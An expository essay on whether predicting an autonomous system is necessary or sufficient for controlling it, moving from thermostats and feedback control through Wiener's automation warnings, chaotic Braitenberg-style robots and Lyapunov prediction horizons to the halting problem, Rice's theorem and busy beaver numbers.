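# Predictability as a criterion for control of simple autonomous systems

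## What does it mean to predict a machine, and what does it mean to control it?

The predictability criterion is the claim that a person controls an autonomous system only if they can predict what it will do. People apply it to weapons, robots and AI agents, often without saying what sort of prediction they mean. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what "prediction" and "control" mean. Both words are easiest to define for machines simple enough to understand completely, such as a household thermostat.

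### Simple autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions for a time without a person directing each one. It is goal-directed if it acts to reach or maintain some state and adjusts when something disturbs that state. The cyberneticians Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, describe this as suppressing deviations from a goal state. A marble in a bowl also returns to one place after a knock, but it does so without intervention, whereas a heated room in January would go cold if the heater stopped. In both cases, many different starting states lead to the same end state, which matters a great deal for prediction.

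A "simple" system here is one with few sensors, few rules and little memory, though its behaviour can still be complicated. A thermostat has one sensor, two rules (heat turns on below one temperature and off above another) and one bit of memory, which records whether the heater is running. A wall-following robot has slightly more of each. The simplest of Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles connect light sensors straight to motors and have no memory.

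Heylighen and Joslyn do not call a thermostat autonomous, because its designers gave it its goal, whereas an organism pursues its own. Engineers tend to use the term more broadly. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), the control theorist Antsaklis calls a system autonomous with respect to particular goals and uncertainties if it can reach those goals unaided despite those uncertainties, wherever the goals came from. This definition suits a question about human control better, since the machines people worry about controlling mostly got their goals from people. It also allows for degrees, because a system is more autonomous if it can reach more goals or withstand more uncertainty. An airport shuttle train on fixed rails has to cope with little beyond the flow of passengers, while a car in a city has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers.

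Antsaklis adds that if there were no uncertainty, designers could program every step ahead of time. So people build autonomous systems for situations in which this is impossible. A standard of control that requires designers to foresee every step is therefore hard to reconcile with the reason for building such machines.

### Predicting actions, outcomes and bounds

Action prediction means saying which steps a system will take. Outcome prediction means saying what end state it will reach, without specifying the steps. Bound prediction means saying what it will not do, or which limits it will stay within. Each kind of prediction is relative to what the predictor knows and how much it can calculate, to a time span, and to how much error the predictor will tolerate. For example, "The heater will come on" can't be judged right or wrong because it gives no time span.

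Take a thermostat that switches a heater on when the room falls to 19.5 °C and off when it reaches 20.5 °C. Suppose the room loses heat in proportion to the gap between indoors and outdoors, with a time constant of ten hours (left alone, it closes about 63% of the gap in that time). Suppose also that the heater, running without a break, would hold the room 40 degrees above the outdoor temperature T. Then the heater's idle and running times in each cycle are

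off time = 10 h × ln[(20.5 − T) / (19.5 − T)]

on time = 10 h × ln[(T + 20.5) / (T + 19.5)]

which gives, in minutes:

| Outdoors | Heater off | Heater on | Full cycle | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 60 | 20 | 80 | 19.5–20.5 °C |
| 5 °C | 40 | 24 | 64 | 19.5–20.5 °C |
| 0 °C | 30 | 30 | 60 | 19.5–20.5 °C |

Suppose the heater has just gone off, and someone forecasts its switching times for a night they expect to be 5 °C, but the night turns out to be 10 °C. They expect the heater to come on at minutes 40, 104 and 168, but it comes on at minutes 60, 140 and 220. The forecast is wrong by 20 minutes, then 36, then 52, and the error grows by 16 minutes with each further cycle. The forecast is already useless by the second firing, because the heater is off for the whole period in which the forecaster expected it to be on. Opening a door can cause a larger error. If it lets the air drop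 to 18.5 °C ten minutes into a 5 °C night, the heater comes on half an hour earlier than forecast, even if the weather forecast was accurate.

The room temperature is easier to predict. The forecast "between 19.5 and 20.5 °C tonight, apart from short dips" was right when it was 10 °C outdoors and would have been right at 0 °C. After the door closes, the room is back in range in about 23 minutes. The forecaster needs to know almost nothing about the weather or the household's habits, because the thermostat compensates for both. But outcome prediction works only under certain conditions, and somebody has to know what they are. At −25 °C outdoors the heater cannot keep up and the room settles at 15 °C, and in a 30 °C heatwave a device that can only heat cannot cool the room.

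Some bounds depend on more assumptions than others. "The room will never fall below 19.5 °C" can fail if someone opens the door. "The heater will not run while the sensor reads above 20.5 °C" follows from the switching rule alone, so it holds in any weather and whether or not a door is open, provided the switch does not stick.

Even the switching times are partly predictable. A person who sees the thermometer at 19.6 °C and falling can predict the next firing to within a few minutes, though nobody can do so days ahead. A forecaster can also predict the number of firings well. Over ten hours the heater fires seven times when it is 10 °C outside, nine times at 5 °C and ten times at 0 °C, so "seven to ten" is a good action prediction for any night with a steady temperature in that range.

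### Control with and without feedback

To control a system is to get it into the states one wants. (A 2026 definition also counts setting goals as part of control.) The heated house has two controllers. The thermostat controls the room temperature, and the householder controls the thermostat by choosing its setting and being able to change it or turn the thermostat off. People arguing about whether "the machine is under control" can go wrong by confusing these two kinds of control.

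Open-loop control means acting on a plan fixed in advance. Suppose the householder replaces the thermostat with a timer that runs the heater for 24 minutes in every 64, which gives an average room temperature of 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors. If the weather settles at 0 °C, the room's average falls to 15 °C, and at 10 °C outdoors it rises to 25 °C. Each degree of error in the forecast outdoor temperature shifts the room's average by one degree. Closed-loop control, or feedback, means acting on continuing observation of the system. The thermostat does this, so the same changes in the weather affect only how often the heater turns on.

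The owner of the timer can predict every firing for the next year to the minute but has little idea how warm the room will be. The owner of the thermostat knows roughly what the temperature will be, with little idea of when the heating will switch on. Antsaklis notes that open-loop control would be enough if the controller's designer had complete knowledge of the system and of everything that will disturb it. Feedback requires much less foresight, but the controller has to observe the system.

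However, the observation has to arrive in time. If the sensor's readings reached the switch three hours late, the heater would keep running for three hours after the room passed 20.5 °C. On a 5 °C night, the room would reach nearly 27 °C even though the thermostat was following its rule perfectly.

### The two claims in the criterion

The predictability criterion is usually stated as the claim that prediction is *necessary* for control, meaning that nobody controls a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. People often move from this to a different claim, that prediction is *sufficient* for control, meaning that operators who can predict what a machine will do have it under control.

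The claim that prediction is sufficient for control faces obvious counterexamples. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead but cannot control them, and passengers on a train with failed brakes may know exactly where it will end up. A defender of the claim has to add that the predictor also has some means of changing the course of events, and time to use it. Control then depends in large part on the means and the time.

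The necessity claim is harder to settle because it depends on the kind of prediction meant. If it means action prediction, the thermostat is a counterexample, since the householder controls the room's temperature without any idea when the heater will turn on. A defender can instead require outcome or bound prediction, which is more plausible and consistent with the thermostat example. But the householder can foresee the temperature because the feedback works, and without the thermostat it would be as hard to foresee as the weather. In this case, predictability looks more like a product of control than a precondition for it.

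### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The argument about whether machines can surprise us is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Her notes also suggest that such a machine can still surprise people, because they can know its procedure completely without knowing the answer. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out beforehand, as long as people knew the series of operations. She had in mind quantities that human calculators kept getting wrong, such as the terms describing the Moon's motion, where published calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients.

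In 1950, Alan Turing answered the version of Ada Lovelace's remark that he thought worth addressing, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry or not at all. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He also described a small program of his on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Turing had the program and could in principle work out every reply, so the machine was predictable to him but not to an outsider who saw only its replies. None of this bears on control, because Turing could run his machines as he pleased even when they surprised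 him.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, tied surprise to control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, and must therefore always remain open to human interference. He granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but worried that they would understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than its overseers may finish its task long before they understand how it is going about it, so their criticism comes too late to change anything.

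Wiener put this in terms of feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves and still be unable to stand, because they get no information about where their limbs are. Similarly, an operator can have a working off switch and not know when to use it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. When observation comes too late, the overseer has to get everything right in advance, like the householder with the timer. This is the best argument for the necessity claim in the early literature, but it makes prediction indispensable only to the extent that feedback fails.

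His examples support him unevenly. He cited the checkers programs of the day, which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and said that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. But the programmers had lost only action prediction. Although they could not foresee the moves, they could foresee that the moves would be legal and that the machine would probably win, and they could switch it off between games. Another of his cases is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The machine's behaviour is easy to predict, since all it does is make bottles. The owner lacked timely news about the market, so if the case is evidence against anything, it is evidence against the sufficiency claim.

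Arthur Samuel of IBM, the engineer who had taught a computer to play checkers, replied that September. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes him naming Wiener as his opponent and restating the belief that Wiener had attacked, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage in which he argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

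That argument is about where behaviour comes from, and it is hard to fault for the machines of 1960, but it does not answer an argument about timing. Samuel came close to conceding Wiener's premise in his account of his program, which Burck (1964) reported for *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?* By then the program beat him consistently, which Samuel attributed to its memory, accuracy and speed, since it could do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Everything it did followed from what he had put in, but he could not have checked it during the game. Samuel nevertheless expected people's ability to control such machines to grow in step with their understanding of them. This view is related to the predictability criterion, but it is more hopeful than Wiener's.

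Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. In comments on an earlier and calmer paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later preoccupation with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. That may be a fair judgment of how computers had turned out by then, but Wiener's argument was about any machine that acts too fast for the people watching it to keep up, and two decades of good results are not enough to refute it.

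## How quickly does a simple goal-seeking robot become hard to predict?

The error in a forecast of a thermostat's switching times grows at a steady rate, which was 16 minutes per cycle in the example of the mild night. With some robots the error grows exponentially, even if the robot has only one sensor and follows a rule that fits in a sentence. A forecast of such a robot's position can become useless in under a minute.

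### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of small machines. The first has one sensor and one motor. The next ones have two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving one wheel. Suppose more light makes a motor run faster, and each sensor connects to the motor on its own side. A lamp ahead and to the left shines more strongly on the left sensor, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer.

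If light slows the motors, the effects reverse. A vehicle with uncrossed wires turns towards the lamp and comes to rest facing it, while one with crossed wires turns away.

Braitenberg half-jokingly called the uncrossed vehicle of the first pair a coward and the crossed one aggressive. Teaching notes from the University of Sussex reprint his reminder that "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". Samuel had said much the same about his checkers program, but Braitenberg, unlike Samuel, was interested in how much of such a machine's behavior people can still fail to foresee.

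Anyone with the wiring diagram can work out what these vehicles will do near a single lamp. This is harder with Braitenberg's vehicle 4, whose wiring is non-linear. In one version, a motor speeds up as the light gets stronger, up to a point, after which more light slows it down. A vehicle like this might head for a lamp, turn away when the light gets too strong, then circle back and repeat this. In other versions, a motor's response jumps at a threshold. Simulating the vehicle can still predict its behaviour, so the Sussex notes go a little too far in describing the behaviour as impossible to predict, in the sense that one has to run the vehicle to find out. But a reader can no longer see the answer from the diagram without working through the steps. How far ahead a simulation remains accurate depends on how quickly small errors grow.

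Braitenberg also claimed that building a machine that behaves in an interesting way is much easier than working out a machine's mechanism by watching it. He called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention. In a passage reprinted in Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007), he argued that many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour, so an observer cannot determine exactly which one a machine uses without opening it. He added that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

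An observer who is wrong about a robot's mechanism can still predict its behavior well until conditions arise in which the real mechanism and the imagined one would behave differently. In a dim room, the aggressive vehicle and a vehicle 4 with crossed wires might both head for the lamp every time. If somebody fits a brighter bulb, one will ram it and the other will turn away. A person who had only watched them in the dim room could not say which would do which, although the person who wired them could.

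### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which two almost identical starting states drift apart. If the two states are a small distance d₀ apart at the start, then after a time t they are typically about

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

apart. If λ is positive, small differences grow exponentially and double every 0.69/λ seconds. If it is negative they shrink, as they do for a marble settling into the bottom of a bowl. Strictly, λ is the average of ln[d(t)/d₀]/t over a very long time, for a starting difference that is vanishingly small. A system with several variables has several exponents, and the largest one usually decides how fast a forecast fails.

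A system is chaotic if it is deterministic (the same starting state always leads to the same future), stays within a bounded region and has a positive Lyapunov exponent. Two identical chaotic robots with exactly the same starting state would behave identically forever, but their behavior is hard to predict because nobody can measure that state exactly.

The prediction horizon is the time for which a forecast stays within a stated error. Suppose a forecaster knows a robot's position to within d₀ and can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast fails at the time T when the error has grown to Δ, so

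d₀ e^(λT) = Δ

Dividing by d₀ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/d₀)

or, in words, the horizon is one over the exponent, times the logarithm of the tolerated error divided by the initial error. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, a long review of the subject, point out that T depends mainly on λ and only very weakly on the two errors, because they appear inside a logarithm. Measuring the starting position ten times more finely adds 2.3/λ seconds to the horizon, however good or bad the measurement was before. Halving λ doubles it.

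### A robot filmed from above

Nehmzow and Walker (2003), in *Quantitative Description of Robot-Environment Interaction Using Chaos Theory*, estimated the exponent for a real machine. They put a Pioneer II, a small wheeled robot, in a square arena with smooth, light-coloured walls and recorded its position every 250 milliseconds with an overhead camera. The robot was programmed to follow the wall for 54 minutes and to move like a billiard ball for another 109 minutes, turning away from obstacles. The exponent was about 0.1 per second for wall following and about 0.3 per second for the billiard-ball behaviour.

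With these figures, the formula gives the following horizons for a forecaster who will accept an error of up to one metre:

| Initial error | Wall following | Bouncing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 46 s | 15 s |
| 1 mm | 69 s | 23 s |
| 0.1 mm | 92 s | 31 s |
| 0.1 nanometres (about the width of an atom) | 230 s | 77 s |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement extends prediction by about 23 seconds for the wall follower and 8 seconds for the bouncing robot. Even someone who could locate the bouncing robot to within the width of an atom could predict its movement for less than a minute and a half.

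Nehmzow and Walker then recorded the bouncing program for 125 minutes with an obstacle in the middle of the arena, and for 136 minutes with the obstacle off centre. The exponent was about 0.3 both times. They concluded that a robot's program affects its behaviour far more than its surroundings do. They found this encouraging because the program is the part people can choose.

That conclusion rests on one robot, two programs and three versions of one arena, and Nehmzow and Walker say the results need consolidating. They also round the exponents they compare to one decimal place, and give a finer figure (0.27) only for the bouncing robot in the arena without obstacles. The wall follower's exponent, rounded to 0.1, could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, which puts its horizon anywhere between 31 and 92 seconds. The obstacles could have changed the bouncing robot's exponent by a fair amount without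 changing the rounded figure. There is also some evidence against the conclusion. In *Chaotic dynamics in evolutionary autonomous mobile robot*, Nakano, Inoue and colleagues (2003) altered a miniature robot's environment step by step and found that the fractal dimension of its internal state (a different measure of how complicated its dynamics are) changed in a regular way.

The horizon formula is an approximation, partly because errors don't grow at a constant rate. The horizon therefore varies from one forecast to the next. Boffetta and colleagues illustrate this with the Lorenz model, a set of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. With one setting of the model, the average horizon is 10.8 time units with a standard deviation of 1.8. With another, it is 8.2 units with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the average is a much less reliable guide to any particular forecast.

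The other reason is that the exponent describes the growth of tiny errors, and larger errors often grow more slowly. *Predictability* gives the weather as an example. Small-scale air currents give the atmosphere a rather large exponent, yet large-scale weather can be forecast about ten days ahead. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* therefore replaces the single exponent with one that depends on the size of the error, which usually gives a longer horizon. A metre is not a tiny error for a robot in a laboratory arena, so the horizons of 46 and 15 seconds may well be too short. They are best read as rough estimates that put the horizon closer to a minute than to an hour.

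### Is it chaos or noise?

Programs that estimate the exponent from a recording find moments when the robot was in nearly the same state and measure how quickly its paths then separated. The paths may separate because the robot's rule amplifies small differences, but also because a wheel slipped or the camera measured the robot's position inaccurately.

Noise seems to have played some part in Nehmzow and Walker's results. They say that wall following should have an exponent very close to zero in ideal conditions, such as a simulation, because the wall keeps bringing the robot back to the same path. If so, much of the measured 0.1 must come from imperfections in the robot, the arena or the recording, and the same imperfections presumably contributed to the 0.3. They also describe the bouncing robot as "moving randomly". If its program used random numbers, those would also separate the paths.

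Other fields have made similar mistakes. Toker, Sommer and D'Esposito (2020), in *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature*, write that the classic tests for chaos are highly sensitive to measurement noise and that the largest Lyapunov exponent is very hard to estimate from a finite, noisy recording. Their procedure first tests whether a recording could have come from a random process and only then tests for chaos. It classified the variability of heartbeats, which some researchers had thought chaotic, as mostly random. *A unified theory of chaos linking nonlinear dynamics and statistical physics* (2010) goes further and argues that, in data affected by noise or outside disturbances, a positive exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove chaos. Longer recordings help, but Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues, in *Chaos or Noise*, argue that no finite recording can show whether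 a signal is deterministic or random at every level of detail. They suggest classifying it only at a particular resolution.

Later studies of robots differ in how carefully they test for chaos. *Embodied robots driven by self-organized environmental feedback* (2019) describes one highly irregular pattern of movement in a five-segment robot as chaotic, but acknowledges that this label rests on visual inspection and not on a formal test. In *Chaotic analysis of embodied and situated agents* (2017), Da Rold recorded the positions of two-wheeled robots with artificially evolved controllers, and checked the recordings for signs of deterministic, non-linear dynamics before estimating how chaotic they were. The robots with chaotic dynamics were harder to forecast in detail, but they adapted better to environments they had not met during evolution.

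Chaos and noise both make long-range action prediction fail, but they differ in what would improve the forecast. If the cause is chaos, measuring the starting state more precisely lets a forecaster predict slightly further ahead. If the cause is slipping wheels, even a perfect measurement of the starting state leaves the later slips unknown. If the noise is mostly in the camera, the robot is more predictable than it appears in the recording.

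### Wall following in simulation

A simulation can leave out wheel slip, so it can show whether a simple rule is enough to produce chaos. Steve Mesburger and Alfred Hübler simulated a wall-following robot in 2006, and *Chaotic Transitions in Wall Following Robots* (Bullen and Ranjan, 2009) describes and extends their work. The robot drives forward at constant speed. Its one sensor points ahead and measures the distance to the nearest part of the wall in its field of view, but not that part's direction or shape. The robot turns right if the wall is too close and left if it is too far away.

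Along a flat wall, the robot settles at a fixed distance. Mesburger and Hübler had it follow a wall shaped like a sine curve instead. With a narrow field of view, its path repeated regularly. As they widened the view, the path went through period doubling, a common route to chaos in which a path repeats after two cycles instead of one, then after four, then eight, until it never repeats.

Bullen and Ranjan replaced the smooth wave with sharp-cornered walls in square, triangular and sawtooth patterns. Chaos first appeared with a field of view of about 68 degrees for the triangular wall and 90 degrees for the square one. With the sawtooth wall, they found traces of chaos even at narrow fields of view where the path looked stable. In all three cases, the chaos died down at around 180 degrees and came back at wider angles.

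A robot with a wider view is harder to predict, probably because its sensor takes in more of the wall but still returns only one distance. With several corners in view, a slight change of position can change which corner is nearest, and so which way the robot turns.

The model is unrealistic in some respects, since the robot can switch instantly from a hard left turn to a hard right one and can drive through the wall. Bullen and Ranjan identified chaos from plots of the robot's path without calculating an exponent, so their results cannot confirm the figure of 0.1 for the Pioneer. The results do suggest that Nehmzow and Walker were too optimistic in expecting simulated wall following to be almost perfectly predictable. That expectation is reasonable for the smooth, straight walls of their arena, but a different wall or sensor can make the same kind of rule chaotic.

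### Chaotic paths inside predictable limits

When the sawtooth wall made the robot's path chaotic, the path still stayed inside a channel that Bullen and Ranjan describe as very narrow and stable. A forecaster could predict that the robot would be somewhere in that channel when it passed the fiftieth tooth, but not how far it would be from the wall. Bound prediction therefore still works here after action prediction fails, which would be enough for a cleaning company that only wanted its robot to stay near the wall.

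A system can also be chaotic as a whole when the part people care about is not. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of an asteroid moving chaotically between two planets. The asteroid pulls very slightly on the planets, so the three-body system has a positive exponent. If the asteroid is small enough, astronomers can still forecast the planets' motion for a very long time, though a careless use of the horizon formula would imply that the planets soon become unpredictable too.

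But a bound inferred from watching a robot may not hold. At one very wide field of view, Bullen and Ranjan's robot travelled backwards along the sawtooth wall, turning in ellipses. Bullen and Ranjan suspect that this is a second attractor, a second pattern of motion that the robot can settle into, and that it may exist for other fields of view too. They also found signs of a second attractor with the triangular and square walls. When there are two attractors, the robot's starting position can determine which one it settles into. Someone who has watched the robot travel forwards a hundred times might therefore wrongly expect it to do the same from a new starting position.

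Mathematical analysis can give a firmer bound. In *The bio-inspired chaotic robot*, Rañó studied a version of Braitenberg's aggressive vehicle whose sensors respond to the amount of free space around it instead of light, so it is drawn towards open areas. Rañó proved that this vehicle's equations of motion are the same as those of a frictionless ball rolling in a hollow. Such a ball moves chaotically in hollows of some shapes and regularly in others, so the vehicle can do both. Shalizi, in *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of Braitenberg's book, had suggested that one of the later, much more elaborate vehicles might be chaotic, but Rañó's proof shows that two sensors and two crossed wires are enough.

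Rañó also proved that the vehicle never hits an obstacle. Its speed depends on the stimulus, which falls smoothly to zero at the edge of every obstacle, so the vehicle slows down and turns as it approaches. The proof covers every starting position and every arrangement of obstacles that meets its assumptions, whether or not the motion is chaotic. We can therefore know that the vehicle will not have crashed in ten minutes' time, even if we cannot predict where it will be.

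Rañó tried the idea on a real robot in a fenced square with sides of 5.3 metres. With one square obstacle in the middle, the robot drove 27 laps around it, always in the same direction. With two obstacles at the sides, its path varied more but still showed no clear sign of chaos. Rañó then shortened the range of the robot's laser sensor without moving the obstacles, and it drove for more than 30 minutes without any clear pattern. In a last run with four irregularly placed obstacles, it hit none of them. He did not measure an exponent, so the claim that the real robot was chaotic rests on the mathematics and on how its path looked. The robot also departed slightly from the proof, because its motors could not run at the very low speeds that the equations require near an obstacle, and Rañó had to add a rule to handle this.

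Some programs shrink the differences between starting conditions, so a forecaster can predict the outcome as well as the limits. In *An Application of Lyapunov Stability Analysis*, Akanyeti, Rañó and colleagues (2009) trained a robot 60 centimetres wide to drive through a one-metre gap. They started it from 20 different positions and it got through every time, typically passing within about 3 centimetres of the centre. When they started it outside the training area, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. They warn that 20 successes do not guarantee a twenty-first. A robot that fails one time in twenty would still get through 20 times in a row more than a third of the time.

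### Why greater intelligence does not remove the limit

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that chaos limits every predictor, however intelligent. One of its examples is pinball. No player can plan a shot that depends on where the ball will go after more than a few bounces, because tiny differences in how the ball leaves the flipper grow with each bounce.

The argument follows from the horizon formula. Suppose a predictor knows the robot's program and the laws of physics perfectly and calculates without error. It still has to measure where the robot is, and any error in that measurement grows at the same rate however capable the predictor is. To forecast the wall follower's position ten minutes ahead to within a metre, with an exponent of 0.1, the predictor would need to know the starting position to within about 10⁻²⁶ metres. That is more than a hundred billion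 times smaller than a proton, and a robot has no meaningful position at that scale. The bouncing robot would require even greater precision. Any unforeseen disturbance, such as a draught or a speck of dust under a wheel, would also ruin the forecast.

This limit applies to detailed, long-range forecasts. A more intelligent predictor might still be much better at working out how often the bouncing robot visits each corner, or at proving that it can never leave the arena. AI Impacts notes that statistics can remain predictable when individual events are not, although even the statistics of some systems may change chaotically. It adds that a very capable pinball player could react faster, or aim for parts of the table where the ball's motion is less chaotic.

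The limit also matters much less to someone who keeps watching, because each new observation corrects the error that has built up. If an observer measures the bouncing robot's position to within a centimetre, the error grows to about 1.3 centimetres after one second and about 20 centimetres after ten. After a minute, the forecast is worthless. Frequent observation also makes it possible to steer a chaotic system with feedback. But if controlling a robot required predicting its position ten minutes ahead, nobody, however intelligent, could control one that bounces around a room.

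Chaos is an obstacle to prediction only because nobody can measure the physical world exactly. A predictor can read a computer program and its input without error, so the limits on predicting what programs do have a different source.

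## Can there be a general method for predicting what a program will do?

Mathematicians have proved that no single method can work out in advance everything we might want to know about every program, even though programs involve no measurement error. A patient enough analyst can still do this for many programs.

### A robot, a door and a stored program

Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door with a program P in its memory. The robot runs P one step at a time and opens the door if and only if P halts.

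Suppose someone has a perfect door predictor, which takes a complete description of any such robot and determines in a finite time, always correctly, whether the robot will ever open its door. Its owner could find out whether any program halts by putting the program in the robot and using the predictor to check whether the door will ever open. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts, which is known as the halting problem. A perfect door predictor therefore cannot exist.

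Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a checker H could take any program's text and an input and always determine correctly whether the program would halt on that input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it will halt, and it halts if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

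The question "Will this robot ever open the door?" is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly for every robot. A simulation can confirm every true "yes", because the door eventually opens, but it can't confirm a "no" on its own. While P is still running, there is no way to tell from the simulation alone whether P will stop in a minute or run forever.

### Deadlines and finite memory

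A deadline makes the question decidable. A forecaster can find out whether the robot will open the door within a million steps by simulating those steps. But the forecast is useful only if it is ready before the robot acts, and no faster method works for every robot.

Suppose a predictor could always determine, in half a million steps, whether a program will do something within a million steps. An engineer could install the predictor in a robot, use it to predict whether the robot will open its own door within a million steps, and program the robot to do the opposite. This is possible because a program can reconstruct its own description and run the predictor on it. The prediction would be ready with nearly half the steps left, so the robot would have time to make it false. A predictor on a much faster computer avoids this problem because the robot can't finish the same calculation in time.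 Wiener worried about machines that work faster than their overseers, and this example shows that speed matters even when the overseer knows the program perfectly.

The halting proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real robot has. A robot with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ internal states, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats itself forever. In principle, running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore shows everything it will do. This is easy for a thermostat with one bit of memory, but the method is useless for most computers because even one kilobyte allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

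### Rice's theorem

The argument applies to more than doors, and in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version. It covers any property of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, the program gives for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can tell for every program whether the program has the property.

The proof resembles the door argument. Suppose a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves exactly like G. The new program has the property if and only if P halts, so a test for the property would solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

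Rice's theorem covers questions such as "Does this program ever output the number 7?" or "Do these two programs always give the same answers?" It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the text is longer than a page. It also does not cover whether a program finishes within 1,000 steps on a particular input, which anyone can check by running it for that many steps.

### How little machinery is enough

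The standard model of a computer in these proofs is the Turing machine, in which a head moves along an endless tape of cells, reading one symbol at a time. A fixed table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next for each combination of symbol and internal state. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if someone writes that machine's description on its tape, so the halting problem is undecidable even for this one machine. Universal machines can be small. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described one with four states and six symbols, whose table has at most 24 entries.

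Rule 110 is simpler still. It acts on a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and updates them all at once. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed that this rule can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. So for some patterns, no procedure can tell for every starting row whether the pattern will ever appear.

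The busy beaver numbers show how soon small machines become difficult to analyse. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes when it starts on a blank tape. Someone who knew S(n) could tell whether any such machine halts by running it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. A program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

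Individual Busy Beaver values can still be proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof that the fifth is 47,176,870. Removing redundant cases reduced about 16.7 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789. The collaboration then used a series of "deciders", programs that each prove whether the machines in a large family halt. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines in Coq, the software that checked the whole argument. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that volunteers finished translating the proof of the fifth value for Lean, a different proof checker, in July 2026, and that Anthropic's AI model Claude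 did much of the work.

Experts had not expected this. Tibor Radó, who invented the problem, wrote in 1963 that even the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady later solved that case, but predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Both men mistook a very hard case for a hopeless one, which is easy to do when the general problem is unsolvable.

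### Six states and Antihydra

Nobody knows the sixth busy beaver number. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports 608 undecided machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of a jump in solved machines that September to AI solvers. The value is enormous, because Blanchard and colleagues report that one six-state machine halts after more steps than a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

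The best-known obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra, discovered in 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a short program that halts if and only if the machine does. The program starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half of itself, rounding the half down. It stops if the counter reaches −1. The number goes 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, while the counter goes 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11. Antihydra halts only if the odd numbers at some point outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

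Almost everyone who has studied it would bet against that. Suppose odd and even came up like the faces of a fair coin, and let p be the chance that the counter ever falls one below its present value. Half the time it falls at once. The other half it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3, so

p = ½ + ½p³

The relevant solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To fall a long way, the counter has to fall one unit many times over, and each further unit multiplies the chance by 0.618. In simulations, the counter stood above 137 billion after 2³⁸ rounds (about 275 billion). From there, its chance of ever reaching −1 would be less than one in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

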